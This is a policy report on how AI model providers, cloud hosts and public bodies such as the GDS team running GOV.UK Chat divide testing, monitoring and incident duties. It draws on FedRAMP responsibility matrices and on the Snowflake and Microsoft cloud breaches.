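# Dividing safety duties between AI model providers and the public bodies that deploy their models

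## What is being divided, and between whom

Public bodies increasingly run services on foundation models, which are large AI models that a company trains for general use and that can support many applications. The public body usually did not train the model and cannot inspect it, and often rents the computers as well. To keep the service safe, several organisations therefore have to divide the work of testing the system, monitoring it in use and acting when it goes wrong. This report is about which organisation should do each task and whether it can.

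### One question and the parties behind the answer

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot inside the British government's GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built a first prototype in 2023 and opened the chatbot to all users of the app in 2026. The app then had 563,000 registered users, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

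*DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service's public record of the pilot version, describes what happens when a citizen types a question such as "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a UTR is the number by which the tax authority identifies a taxpayer). The chat application scans the question for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. Otherwise it stores the question and sends it to Anthropic's language model Claude, which sorts it by type. A second model, Amazon's Titan, turns the question into numbers so that the application can find passages of similar meaning among roughly 700,000 extracts from GOV.UK pages. Claude writes an answer from those passages. A language model then checks the draft's tone and quality before the citizen sees it, with links to the source pages.

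Four roles are involved in producing that answer. GDS is the public deployer, the body that puts the system to use. The integrator builds the application on the model; here it is a team inside GDS, though elsewhere it may be a contractor. Amazon is the host, which runs the model for GDS on Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models. Anthropic is the model provider, which trained Claude and makes it available. One firm can have more than one role, as Amazon does by supplying one of the models as well as the computers. Government departments write the guidance, so an out-of-date page can lead to a wrong answer even if everyone in these four roles has done their job.

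The parties differ greatly in what they can see and change. Anthropic controls the training data and the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its output. GDS neither trains nor adjusts Claude, but it can switch to a different model and has done so once, after starting with the technology behind ChatGPT. It also writes the system instructions, the standing text that the application sends to the model with each question. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice* (2025) states that Claude runs inside accounts that GDS controls, that GDS keeps conversations for 12 months, and that Anthropic has no access to the questions or the guidance sent with them. Amazon stores and processes the data on GDS's behalf.

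GOV.UK Chat involves no decision about the citizen. The tool summarises guidance, and the citizen decides what to do with it. If a benefits office used the same chain to help assess claims, the office would decide each claim, and the company that trained the model would know nothing about the claimant.

### Three duties

The evaluation duty is to test a model or system before use and again after it changes. Anthropic can test Claude, but only the Government Digital Service (GDS) can test whether its own application gives the right answer about UTR. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) lists six criteria, including whether an answer sticks to the retrieved guidance and whether it leaves anything out. The team scores answers automatically against prepared examples, and subject experts read conversation logs. It has also brought in the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models,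 to test the system by attacking it.

The monitoring duty begins once the system is live, and involves observing it in use and noticing faults, misuse or changes in behaviour. The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs automated checks that flag possible problems for a person to review. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that GDS counted 508 attempts over two pilots to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and that its safeguards stopped all of them. The count can only include attempts that GDS recognised.

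The incident duty is the duty to contain, report, investigate and repair a failure, and to tell those affected. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that shows how much this can involve. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4, the Claude model in the GOV.UK pilot, went to the wrong servers and got worse answers. The share of requests affected was 0.8% at first. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock the peak was 0.18%. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock when it published its account.

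Users had complained for weeks before Anthropic found the cause. Its tests had missed the problem, and its privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. There is no evidence that the fault affected GOV.UK Chat.

### Doing the work, answering for it, and taking the blame

People often use "responsible" for several different things. In what follows, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for its being done. The GDS team runs the tests on GOV.UK Chat; the director of products and services answers for the service. (The director's official title is "senior responsible owner", which doesn't help.)

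Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat accountability as a relationship in which one party explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. On that view, naming a party as responsible for a duty doesn't make it accountable unless it also has to answer to such a forum.

Legal liability is also separate, because statutes and courts settle it and need not follow what the parties agreed. Cobbe and her co-authors note that in data protection cases the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to who actually controls the processing than to the contract. Liability can also reach far up the supply chain. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites a recent lawsuit over a suicide in which Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology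 knowing the risks, though it had no direct part in deployment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the makers of defective components and software.

A department can also face public blame for the part of the chain it controls least. In an October 2025 exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government had known, when it selected Anthropic for GOV.UK Chat, that the company had downloaded over seven million pirated books to train Claude. A government whip had to reply on the department's behalf.

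### The responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix is a table that shows who does what, with duties in the rows and parties in the columns. Cloud companies and their customers have long divided security duties this way, and industry groups now publish matrices for AI. One common version, which project managers call a RACI chart, uses R for responsible, A for accountable, C for consulted and I for informed. Here is a small one for an imaginary government chatbot.

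| Duty | Public deployer | Integrator | Host | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model before its release | I | I | I | A, R |
| Test the chatbot's answers before launch and after every model change | A | R | – | C |
| Read a sample of conversations each week for wrong answers | A | R | – | – |
| Repair a fault in how the model runs, and tell customers | I | I | R | A |

Each row has exactly one A. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from a Californian university's project office, allows a second R in rare cases but never a second A, and the University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix* tells project teams to resolve any row with two As. Without this rule, the host and the model provider in the last row of the example could each plausibly say that a serving fault was the other's responsibility. The rule makes them decide who is accountable before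 a fault occurs.

The rule is weaker between organisations, though. Within one organisation, a manager can normally enforce the chart. Nobody manages both a government department and its model provider, so the chart binds them only as far as a contract or a law requires. The law may also make more than one party accountable. For example, EU data protection law allows for joint controllers, which are two or more organisations that all answer for the same processing. Drafters can also forget to include a party or a task. The example above has no column for the departments that write the guidance and no row for the out-of-date page.

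### Why duties go missing

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together. He proposed judging each person by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion.

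Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, is strict about the excuses officials give to avoid blame. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent, and an official who could not have foreseen a particular mistake may still have been bound to expect mistakes of that kind. "I had no choice" usually means that the choices were unpleasant. The plea that somebody else would have done it anyway also fails, because it would excuse every possible substitute too and leave nobody responsible. Thompson concedes, however, that the harm an organisation does can exceed anything its members did individually. He therefore proposes making particular people responsible in advance for overseeing the organisation's structure and changing it when it is faulty. He admits that this involves more people, but their duties are more exactly defined. A responsibility matrix is a modest attempt to assign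 duties in the same way.

Thompson was mostly concerned with people inside an organisation. Cobbe and her co-authors apply the problem to a chain of organisations, which adds an obstacle they call the accountability horizon, the point beyond which a party cannot see. A company typically knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with. The model provider doesn't know all the ways customers use the model, and the customers don't know how the provider trained and tested it. They argue that in many cases no party knows enough about both to assess the risk of the whole system. Testing the parts separately doesn't solve this, because each test may have assumed different threats.

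This argument only partly describes GOV.UK Chat. GDS knows its main suppliers by name and had engineering support from Anthropic, which a small firm paying by credit card would not get. The argument is also conceptual. Three years later, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still found empirical documentation of these relationships relatively underdeveloped, so nobody can say with much confidence how common the worst cases are.

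The horizon is a limit on what parties can know. Cobbe and her co-authors also describe how providers deliberately limit their responsibility through take-it-or-leave-it contracts, which reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim liability for what happens through its use. Customers are badly placed to object, because a customer may depend on the provider for its whole application, while a provider with thousands of customers depends very little on any one of them.

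Governments have an incentive to divide responsibilities in ways that shield them from blame. In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood describes organisational design as one of the main forms of blame avoidance. A government can set up a separate office, or hand a service to a contractor, partly to direct criticism away from itself. Hood doesn't think blame avoidance is all bad, since arguing over blame can help establish who was responsible.

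It also doesn't reliably work. Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, cites a poll from Britain's railway crisis of late 2000 in which 80% of respondents said that Railtrack, the private company in charge of the tracks, should take the blame. But 42% also held the previous Conservative government, which had privatised the railways, "greatly to blame". When fuel prices rose that autumn, 63% of respondents in another poll mainly blamed the British government, although oil exporters were limiting production and world prices were rising. These polls are snapshots of single crises and don't measure how delegation affected blame, but they make it unwise for a minister to assume that an A in the supplier's column will satisfy the public.

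### The test for each case

The test for each of the following cases is whether the party given a duty had the information, power and incentive to carry it out.

Information and power come from Thompson's two excuses, and his strict limits on them apply here too. A party cannot plead ignorance of something it could reasonably have found out. A public deployer cannot plead powerlessness just because it cannot repair a model, since it can still switch the model off. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar standard for AI supply chains, allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Incentive is a separate consideration because, as Hood and Cobbe describe, a party may know about a fault and be able to fix it, yet find it cheaper to leave the cost with somebody else.

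If the routing fault of August 2025 had reached a government chatbot on Bedrock, Anthropic could have corrected the routing, and complaints from so many customers would have given it a strong incentive to do so. But it would have lacked information, because its tests had missed the fault and it could not read the government's conversations. The deployer could have read them, but at the peak rate on Bedrock about 18 in every 10,000 requests would have been misrouted, and nothing would have distinguished the resulting errors from the model's ordinary mistakes. The deployer's only remedies would have been to change models or close the service.

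The last row of the example matrix gives the incident duty to the model provider and lists the deployer only as a party to be informed. This sends information in the wrong direction, because the deployer holds the evidence. The matrix also needs a duty on the deployer to send the provider examples of bad answers. For GOV.UK Chat, that would mean revisiting the promise to users in its privacy notice that no data goes to Anthropic.

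## How cloud security duties are assigned, control by control

Amazon was dividing security duties with its cloud customers long before it rented out the language models behind GOV.UK Chat. The division covers protecting data and systems from theft, tampering and loss, not whether a chatbot's answers are right. But much like a public body using somebody else's model, cloud customers depend on equipment they did not build and mostly cannot inspect.

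### Security "of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that lets many customers share one machine. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes its data, applications and the permissions it gives its users.

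The division of duties depends on which service the customer rents. A customer using EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual computers, has to install security updates for the operating system, maintain any added software and configure the firewall. With S3, a storage service, Amazon also runs the operating system and the platform, but the customer still manages its data, chooses the encryption options and decides who gets access.

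The industry calls these levels infrastructure as a service (rented computers and storage), platform as a service (a managed place for customers to run their own code) and software as a service (a finished application such as email). Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility shared fate* assigns most of the security work to the customer for infrastructure and to the provider for finished software, with platforms in between. For platforms, the US National Security Agency's guidance *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) has the provider secure everything up to the platform software, while the customer secures its own code, configures the service and restricts traffic between applications.

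According to Google Cloud, the provider is always responsible for the underlying network and infrastructure, and the customer for its access policies and data. An agency that buys finished software to avoid security work therefore still decides who can log in and how. Those login controls were the weak point in 2024, when attackers used stolen passwords against customers of the data company Snowflake.

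The division of duties can also vary within one service. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for the US government, runs a platform called cloud.gov for other federal agencies on top of Amazon's government cloud. GSA's *Cloud.gov Shared Responsibility Model* describes three ways to put an application on the platform. An agency can use a standard "buildpack", a package containing the programming language and its supporting software, which cloud.gov keeps up to date. If the agency brings its own buildpack, it must also patch that. If it brings a Docker container, a sealed bundle that includes parts of an operating system, it must update everything inside.

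Even with the standard buildpack, cloud.gov tells agencies to "restage" their applications (rebuild them on the current software) at least once a month. Until an agency does so, its application doesn't receive the updates that cloud.gov has already made.

### From two halves to a list of controls

The division between security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud is too coarse for an auditor, who needs to know about particular safeguards. A specific safeguard that somebody can check, such as reviewing logs every week, is called a control. AWS sorts controls by who operates them. Customers fully inherit the physical protection of its data centres, meaning that they rely on it without repeating it. Patching is a shared control that works only if AWS fixes flaws in its infrastructure and customers fix flaws in their own operating systems and applications. A few controls belong to the customer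 alone, such as keeping data within a particular secure zone.

The US government formally sorts these duties through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. The White House budget office set it up in 2011, partly so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service from scratch, and GSA now manages it. FedRAMP uses a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control has a code, such as AU for audit logs, CA for assessment or IR for incident response.

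A cloud provider that wants federal customers writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control. A customer responsibility matrix accompanies the plan. Cloud.gov's *Release of Cloud.gov Pages Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* announced one for its website-publishing service. That matrix summarizes each control, shows whether cloud.gov, the customer, or both handle it, and includes guidance on which controls a customer can inherit in full or in part.

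Duties can be divided within a single control. AC-8 requires a notice warning users that they are on a government system. In the matrix for its online mapping software, Esri makes the customer responsible for following its own policies on displaying the notice, but the customer inherits part (b) of AC-8, which keeps the notice on screen until the user acknowledges it.

According to *Cloud.gov Compliance & Controls*, agencies can inherit over 60% of NIST's controls from the platform. That saves an agency a great deal of paperwork, but the percentage doesn't measure risk. The remaining controls include those that protect the agency's own code.

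### Who checks each part

FedRAMP (2023) sets rules for checking security controls in its security plan template for low-impact services, where a breach would do limited harm. The rules involve the provider, the agency and an independent assessor, which FedRAMP calls a third-party assessment organisation.

For customers to inherit a control in full, the provider must ensure that it meets federal requirements, and the assessor must validate that customers can inherit it. If customers can inherit it only when they use the service in a certain way, the provider must describe that use, and the assessor validates the control for that use only.

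For a shared control, the provider documents both its own part and the agency's, but the assessor tests only the provider's part. For a customer control, the agency handles implementation, documentation and testing. FedRAMP states that the provider is not responsible for having the customer's controls tested. The provider also does not have to test how the agency has implemented the controls that the agency inherits.

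Two further rules limit inheritance so that it doesn't rest on unchecked promises. First, a provider can inherit controls only from another service that FedRAMP has authorised. If it builds on any other service, it remains fully responsible for the control, even if another company does the work. Second, no organisation can fully inherit the first control in each family of the catalogue, which requires written policies and procedures, so every organisation must document what its own people do, however much it rents.

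On the agency's side, a senior official must accept the inherited controls and authorise the system before it starts operating. A responsibility matrix would mark this official "A", for accountable, because they personally answer for the decision to rely on the provider's work.

That decision depends on the quality of the evidence, and the agency cannot test most inherited controls itself. The provider hires the assessor, which gives the assessor some reason to keep the provider happy. FedRAMP (2026) now makes providers responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, including material from an assessor or adviser. This should discourage careless claims, but it would not by itself expose a false one, such as the claim by Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, that it met an identity-checking standard.

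### Three controls on cloud.gov

Suppose an agency uses cloud.gov to run an online form for booking appointments. Agencies can get cloud.gov's full matrix by requesting its FedRAMP package, but the public documentation has enough detail to trace three controls. The table combines that documentation with the requirements in FedRAMP's template.

| Control | FedRAMP's requirement | Cloud.gov's part | The agency's part |
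|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Test at least once a year | Test the platform | Test the booking form; inherit nothing |
| Log review (AU-6) | Review at least once a week | Record and review platform events | Set up the form's logs and review them |
| Incident reporting (IR-6) | Report suspected incidents within federal deadlines | Report platform incidents | Detect and report incidents in the form, and alert cloud.gov |

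A penetration test is a simulated attack on a system. Testers who attack the platform will not find that the booking form lets one citizen see another's appointment, because that flaw is in the agency's code. Yet cloud.gov's matrix used to list this control as "Partial", meaning the agency could inherit some of it. Cloud.gov corrected the entry to "No" in its August 2021 *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)*.

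An agency relying on the old entry could reasonably have counted cloud.gov's test towards its own duty. It might then have commissioned a narrower test of the form, or none, and its paperwork would still have looked complete. The announcement doesn't mention any agency that did this, so the harm is hypothetical. It also doesn't explain how the error arose.

Cloud.gov changed two other entries from "Partial" to "No" at the same time, one for logging out inactive users and one for local access. It changed others in the opposite direction. For example, agencies could now fully inherit the controls for log storage capacity and internet telephony, the latter because cloud.gov does not support internet telephony. An entry that understates what agencies can inherit only causes some unnecessary work, but an agency that wrongly believes it has inherited a control leaves a gap and has no reason to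 look for it. Cloud.gov undergoes a FedRAMP assessment every year, so assessment evidently doesn't guarantee that every entry is right.

Log review divides more naturally, because each side can interpret different events. Cloud.gov can recognise an attack on the platform, but only the agency is likely to know that a clerk who opens 400 appointment records in one evening is acting unusually. Cloud.gov's documentation divides a related control, log generation, so that the platform records its own events and the agency sets up logging in its application. The documentation also advises agencies to monitor their logs daily and review security alerts weekly.

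FedRAMP also requires the provider and customer here to document how they coordinate the review of logs, and the official who authorises the system must accept the arrangement. The model-serving fault described earlier shows why this is needed. Where many customers share a system, the provider must also document how it will give each customer analysis and reports on that customer's own data. These requirements are meant to get information to the party that can use it, which assigning Rs and As alone doesn't do.

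Incident reporting is the most awkward of the three. Cloud.gov's *Contingency/incident plans* quotes its matrix entries for the related duties of handling incidents and testing the response. Cloud.gov plans for platform problems, such as one with the operating system. The agency has to define which events count as suspicious and how quickly to report them, and it has to have and test its own response procedures. It should also record which team member will notify cloud.gov. *Application Incident Response & Contingency Planning* lists what to send: the time of the incident, the names of the affected resources, and any relevant logs.

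Under FedRAMP's *Incident Communication* rules, a provider must in turn report both suspected and confirmed incidents, and send a final report to the agency official who authorised the system.

These duties are clear enough once everyone knows where the fault is, but at the start of an incident often nobody does. Strange queries to the booking database could come from a flaw in the form, a stolen password or a breach of the underlying platform. Google Cloud concedes that incident management is an "often overlooked" area in which the two sides' responsibilities "aren't easily defined". The Carnegie Endowment's *Incident Handling Procedures* (2022) likewise found no uniform template or widely accepted standard for dividing responsibility in a cloud incident, including who should notify the people affected. Companies commonly settle this in individual contracts. Attacks by foreign states complicate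 the division further, because governments have traditionally been responsible for countering them, with cloud providers in a supporting role.

### Why the method suits security

Most security controls are easy to put in a matrix, partly because they are fairly stable. "Review the logs every week" will mean the same thing next year, so an agency can rely on an assessment for some time. FedRAMP requires a new review when a provider makes a significant change.

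An assessor can also check them, for example by asking to see the records of the last eight weekly reviews. The quality of those reviews is harder to judge.

Most importantly, cloud security controls are separable. A data centre's door lock works equally well whatever software is running inside, so Amazon can have it assessed once and many customers can rely on the result. Patching divides cleanly between platform and application. The separation is not perfect, as the monthly restaging on cloud.gov shows, and Google Cloud points out that customers who combine several services have to work out how their controls interact. But controls are separable often enough for duties to be assigned one control at a time.

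Anthropic's data security can be assessed separately from GDS's, but the correctness of a GOV.UK Chat answer cannot be certified in parts. It depends on the model, the system instructions and the retrieved guidance together. A matrix can still assign the job of testing the answers, but GDS cannot inherit the result from Anthropic.

### What happens in the customer's column

Even for security, a good division of duties doesn't ensure that the customer does its share. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, examined continuous monitoring, preparation for incidents, and service agreements with providers for two cloud systems at each of four federal agencies. Only three of the eight systems passed in all three areas.

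Several of the gaps were in log review and incident response. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a directive requiring it to collect audit logs from all its cloud systems, but it gave GAO no evidence that it had collected or reviewed them for either system. Its officials said a vendor had tested incident response for one system in October 2025, but they could not produce evidence of the test. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed the monitoring reports from the provider of its platform system, and said the teams responsible had moved in a reorganisation.

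GAO says its sample doesn't represent all agencies. It also treated missing evidence as a failure to implement the practice, so some agencies may have done work they could not prove. Still, the agencies already had these duties, in a programme then 15 years old. The provider's assessor isn't required to test them, and an agency that neglects its logs may notice no difference until something goes wrong.

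Some agencies also lacked the means to enforce their providers' duties. For three of the eight systems, the service agreement did not fully define the expected performance, how to measure it and what would happen if the provider fell short. Without such terms in the contract, a matrix gives an agency little power over its provider.

### Shared fate

Google objects that the usual model sets out who is responsible for what but "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes". Each service has its own settings, the services keep changing, and customers make mistakes when configuring them. Google Cloud attributes most cloud breaches to such misconfiguration, but its citation is weak because it is an industry list of threats that ranks misconfiguration third.

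According to ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, customers lack oversight of a tool's underlying security, while the provider lacks oversight of how securely customers use it. Chuvakin (2023), writing from Google Cloud's security office, says in *Why Shared Fate is a Better Way to Manage Cloud Risk* that finger-pointing commonly follows a breach.

Under Google's alternative, "shared fate", the provider still secures its own infrastructure but also helps customers secure what they build on it. It offers secure configurations that customers can deploy without changes, recommends particular settings instead of only listing the options, and supplies tools that detect threats. Google has also worked with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz on a scheme that lets customers share data about their security with the insurers and get a quote.

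Intruder's guide *Google Cloud Security* dismisses Google's "shared fate" model as "just an assertion that they intend to take security seriously". Both companies have a commercial interest here, since Intruder sells security software and Google sells cloud services. The criticism is a little unfair, because a secure default protects customers who never open the settings page, which a responsibility matrix can't do. But the name "shared fate" suggests more than Google delivers. Customers remain responsible for access policies and data, and although insurers may cover some of their losses, Google describes no commitment to bear them itself.

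Google presents shared fate as building on shared responsibility, which seems right. Shared fate makes the customer more likely to carry out its duties, but the customer still needs to know what they are.

FedRAMP also concedes, in its *RFC-0015 Recommended Secure Configuration Standard*, a draft released for comment, that its existing matrix workbook "does not effectively support the underlying intent", which is to give customers simple instructions for setting up a service securely. For example, a row that assigns access control to the customer doesn't help an administrator who has dozens of settings to configure.

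In the NIST slides *Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) Leveraged Authorizations and Customer Responsibilities*, Ruf (2020) prefers that customers read the provider's full security plan in machine-readable form, which would make the matrix unnecessary. The matrix is for customers without that access, so on this view it is partly a substitute for information the provider withholds.

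### What FedRAMP 20x changes for the customer

In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a reform that mainly aims to have providers generate evidence of their security automatically and continuously. FedRAMP's older rules, known as Rev5, already required monthly scans and monthly updates on known weaknesses, but much of the evidence was prose. Computers can check the new evidence far more often. *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026), from the advisory firm Aprio, overstates the difference by contrasting the new evidence with written statements that a person reviewed once.

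FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reported the release of the finished rules in 2026. Under these rules, according to Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x Roadmap*, an "authorization" is now called a "certification", and the low, moderate and high impact levels have become Classes B, C and D, with a temporary Class A for newcomers. Existing Rev5 authorisations remain valid, but agencies should move to the new kind by September 2027, according to GAO's timeline.

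The most useful change for agencies may be in the instructions they receive. Since 1 March 2026, FedRAMP's *Recommended Secure Configuration* rules have required providers on the Rev5 path to supply guidance on configuring their services securely. Providers must still maintain the customer responsibility matrix, which this guidance supplements. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires providers to explain in their certification package how to obtain and use the guidance, and FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require a public link to it.

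FedRAMP's draft standard went further by recommending, but not requiring, that providers start administrators' accounts on secure settings, let customers compare their current settings with the recommended ones, and let them export the settings in a machine-readable format. An agency with these tools could check much of its own configuration in minutes. This is quite close to shared fate, except that the customer's government is requesting these tools rather than the seller offering them.

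For incident reporting, 20x simplifies an existing FedRAMP policy. FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures* (2025) give a provider one hour from identifying an incident to report it to FedRAMP and every agency customer. The provider uses the contact details each agency has supplied, so each agency has a small, easily forgotten duty to keep them current. If the named contact has left, the provider can meet its deadline without the warning reaching anyone at the agency.

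The agency still has to configure the service, test its booking form and read its own logs. It will also have a steady supply of evidence from the provider to review. Unless someone at the agency has the time and skill to read that evidence, it will be no more useful than the monitoring reports that the State Department could not show it had reviewed.

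## Cloud breaches in which the division of duties failed

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other organisations. The 2024 thefts from its customers succeeded because those customers let people log in with a password alone. Snowflake could have protected them by changing a default setting. The Microsoft breach a year earlier was the provider's failure. Spies obtained one of Microsoft's keys and read the email of senior American officials until a customer noticed. Most of the affected customers had little chance of noticing, because the log that recorded the spies' access cost extra.

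### Snowflake's optional login check

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. In early 2024 Snowflake offered this check to its customers but didn't require them to use it.

The thieves logged in with stolen passwords, so they didn't have to defeat any of Snowflake's software. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that helped Snowflake investigate, traced the passwords to malware on computers that Snowflake did not own, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Some of the passwords were several years old, as CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* reported, and evidently nobody had changed them.

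The earliest sign of the campaign dates from 14 April 2024. Five days later Mandiant began examining stolen data without knowing whose database it came from. By 14 May it had identified several affected Snowflake customers. Mandiant and Snowflake alerted law enforcement on 22 May. The thieves advertised the data on criminal forums and tried to extort money from many of the victims.

About 165 organisations received a warning, fewer than 2% of Snowflake's nearly 10,000 customers at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* gives 165 as the number potentially exposed, though some later reports treat it as the number robbed. The other customers were not necessarily using the second check, since the thieves may not have had their passwords.

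The victims included large, experienced organizations such as AT&T, the retailers Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus, and a public body, the Los Angeles Unified School District. Ticketmaster alone lost 560 million customer records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025).

Snowflake says nobody breached its platform. The thieves used valid passwords, and each customer was responsible for deciding whether its users had to use multi-factor authentication. In court, Snowflake described the thefts as separate breaches of different clients, each involving that client's own login details.

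People whose data was stolen blame Snowflake's choices as well as its customers'. In most of their lawsuits, they call Snowflake's policy on multi-factor authentication a critical factor, because the company chose a default that let customers do without it. They also argue that Snowflake's "shared responsibility" model made it jointly responsible with its customers for protecting the data. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order*, an October 2024 decision by the federal judges who group similar lawsuits, listed the limits of that model among the unresolved questions.

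Snowflake's interpretation is the more conventional one, because cloud companies normally leave access policies to the customer. But it barely addresses the default setting, which Snowflake chose and which applied to every account whose owner did nothing. Snowflake also ran the login system, so it could find out how many accounts accepted a password alone, while each customer could see only its own.

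Many database logins come from automated programs, which can't read a code off a phone, so suddenly changing the default to require one would lock them out. This justifies exempting programs and giving notice, but it is a weak reason to leave the check optional for people.

Snowflake later came to agree. In June 2024 it said it was developing a plan to require the check, and in July it let administrators require it across an account. From October 2024 it made the check the default for human users in new accounts, and it began phasing out password-only logins in existing ones. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage repairs, but the change does show that a safer default was feasible.

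### What the courts have decided about Snowflake

The Panel combined 45 lawsuits from eight federal districts before one judge, Brian Morris, in Montana, where Snowflake has its principal executive office. At least 20 suits, counting related ones still to join, named both Snowflake and one of its clients. AT&T wanted a single case that included Snowflake, but Snowflake wanted the cases kept separate, which would probably have directed more attention to what each customer had done wrong.

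In late October 2025 Morris refused most of the defendants' requests to end the claims. MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025) reported that claims under consumer laws in California, Montana and Massachusetts could proceed. Grande (2025), in *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*, reported that the case included negligence claims and that Ticketmaster and the online lending marketplace LendingTree remained in it alongside Snowflake. LendingTree had tried to send its customers' claims to private arbitration, but failed because it had not given them sufficient notice of the arbitration clause, according to Bloomberg Law's *LendingTree Barred From Arbitrating Snowflake Data Breach Claims* (2025).

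The most interesting ruling for public bodies concerned the Los Angeles schools. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reported that parents and students could go ahead with claims of negligence and breach of consumer protection law. These families had not chosen Snowflake and had no say over its settings. If their negligence claim succeeds, a supplier will owe a duty of care to the people a public body serves, even where the division of duties assigns the safeguard to the public body.

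None of these rulings establishes that Snowflake was at fault. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

Two Snowflake customers have already settled lawsuits over the data breach. Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) reported that Judge Morris gave final approval to settlements of $10 million by Advance Auto Parts and $3.5 million by Neiman Marcus.

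The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) details the Neiman Marcus settlement. The thieves took information about millions of Neiman Marcus customers and employees, mostly names, contact details and expired gift cards. After about $1.2 million in lawyers' fees and costs, less than $2.3 million of the settlement was left to cover administration and pay the people affected. Tens of thousands of them filed claims.

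Neiman Marcus at first sent warning letters to only 64,472 people, because some states require notice when a person's driving licence is exposed. The rest got no letter, either because the thieves had taken less sensitive information or because their state didn't require one. A duty to "notify those affected" in a responsibility matrix can therefore cover only a small fraction of the people whose data was stolen, unless the matrix also defines who counts as affected.

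On 19 December 2025, at the request of both sides, the US District Court for the District of Montana dismissed the Advance Auto plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake and barred them from bringing those claims again. The *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) contains no reasons and no mention of a payment by Snowflake. The Neiman Marcus plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake ended the same way that day. These are the latest orders on the court's page for the combined case, *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*. They don't cover the Los Angeles families or decide whether Snowflake's default was negligent.

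### A stolen key at Microsoft

When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's rented email service, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user to the mail server. The system signs the token with a secret cryptographic key, and the server checks the signature. A thief who has the key can forge tokens for other people without their passwords.

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, with ties to the Chinese government, used a key from 2016 to break into Microsoft Exchange Online. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts that investigated major incidents.

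Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. But at customers' request, Microsoft had started listing its consumer and business keys in one place, without adequately updating the software that distinguished them. As a result, the stolen key could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

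| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2023 | Storm-0558 starts reading mailboxes, or possibly earlier |
| 15–16 June | The State Department notices unusual access and contacts Microsoft |
| 19 June | State confirms the intrusion; Microsoft warns a British organisation |
| 23 June | Microsoft warns the Commerce Department |
| 24 June–3 July | Microsoft disables the key, replaces others and repairs the flaw |
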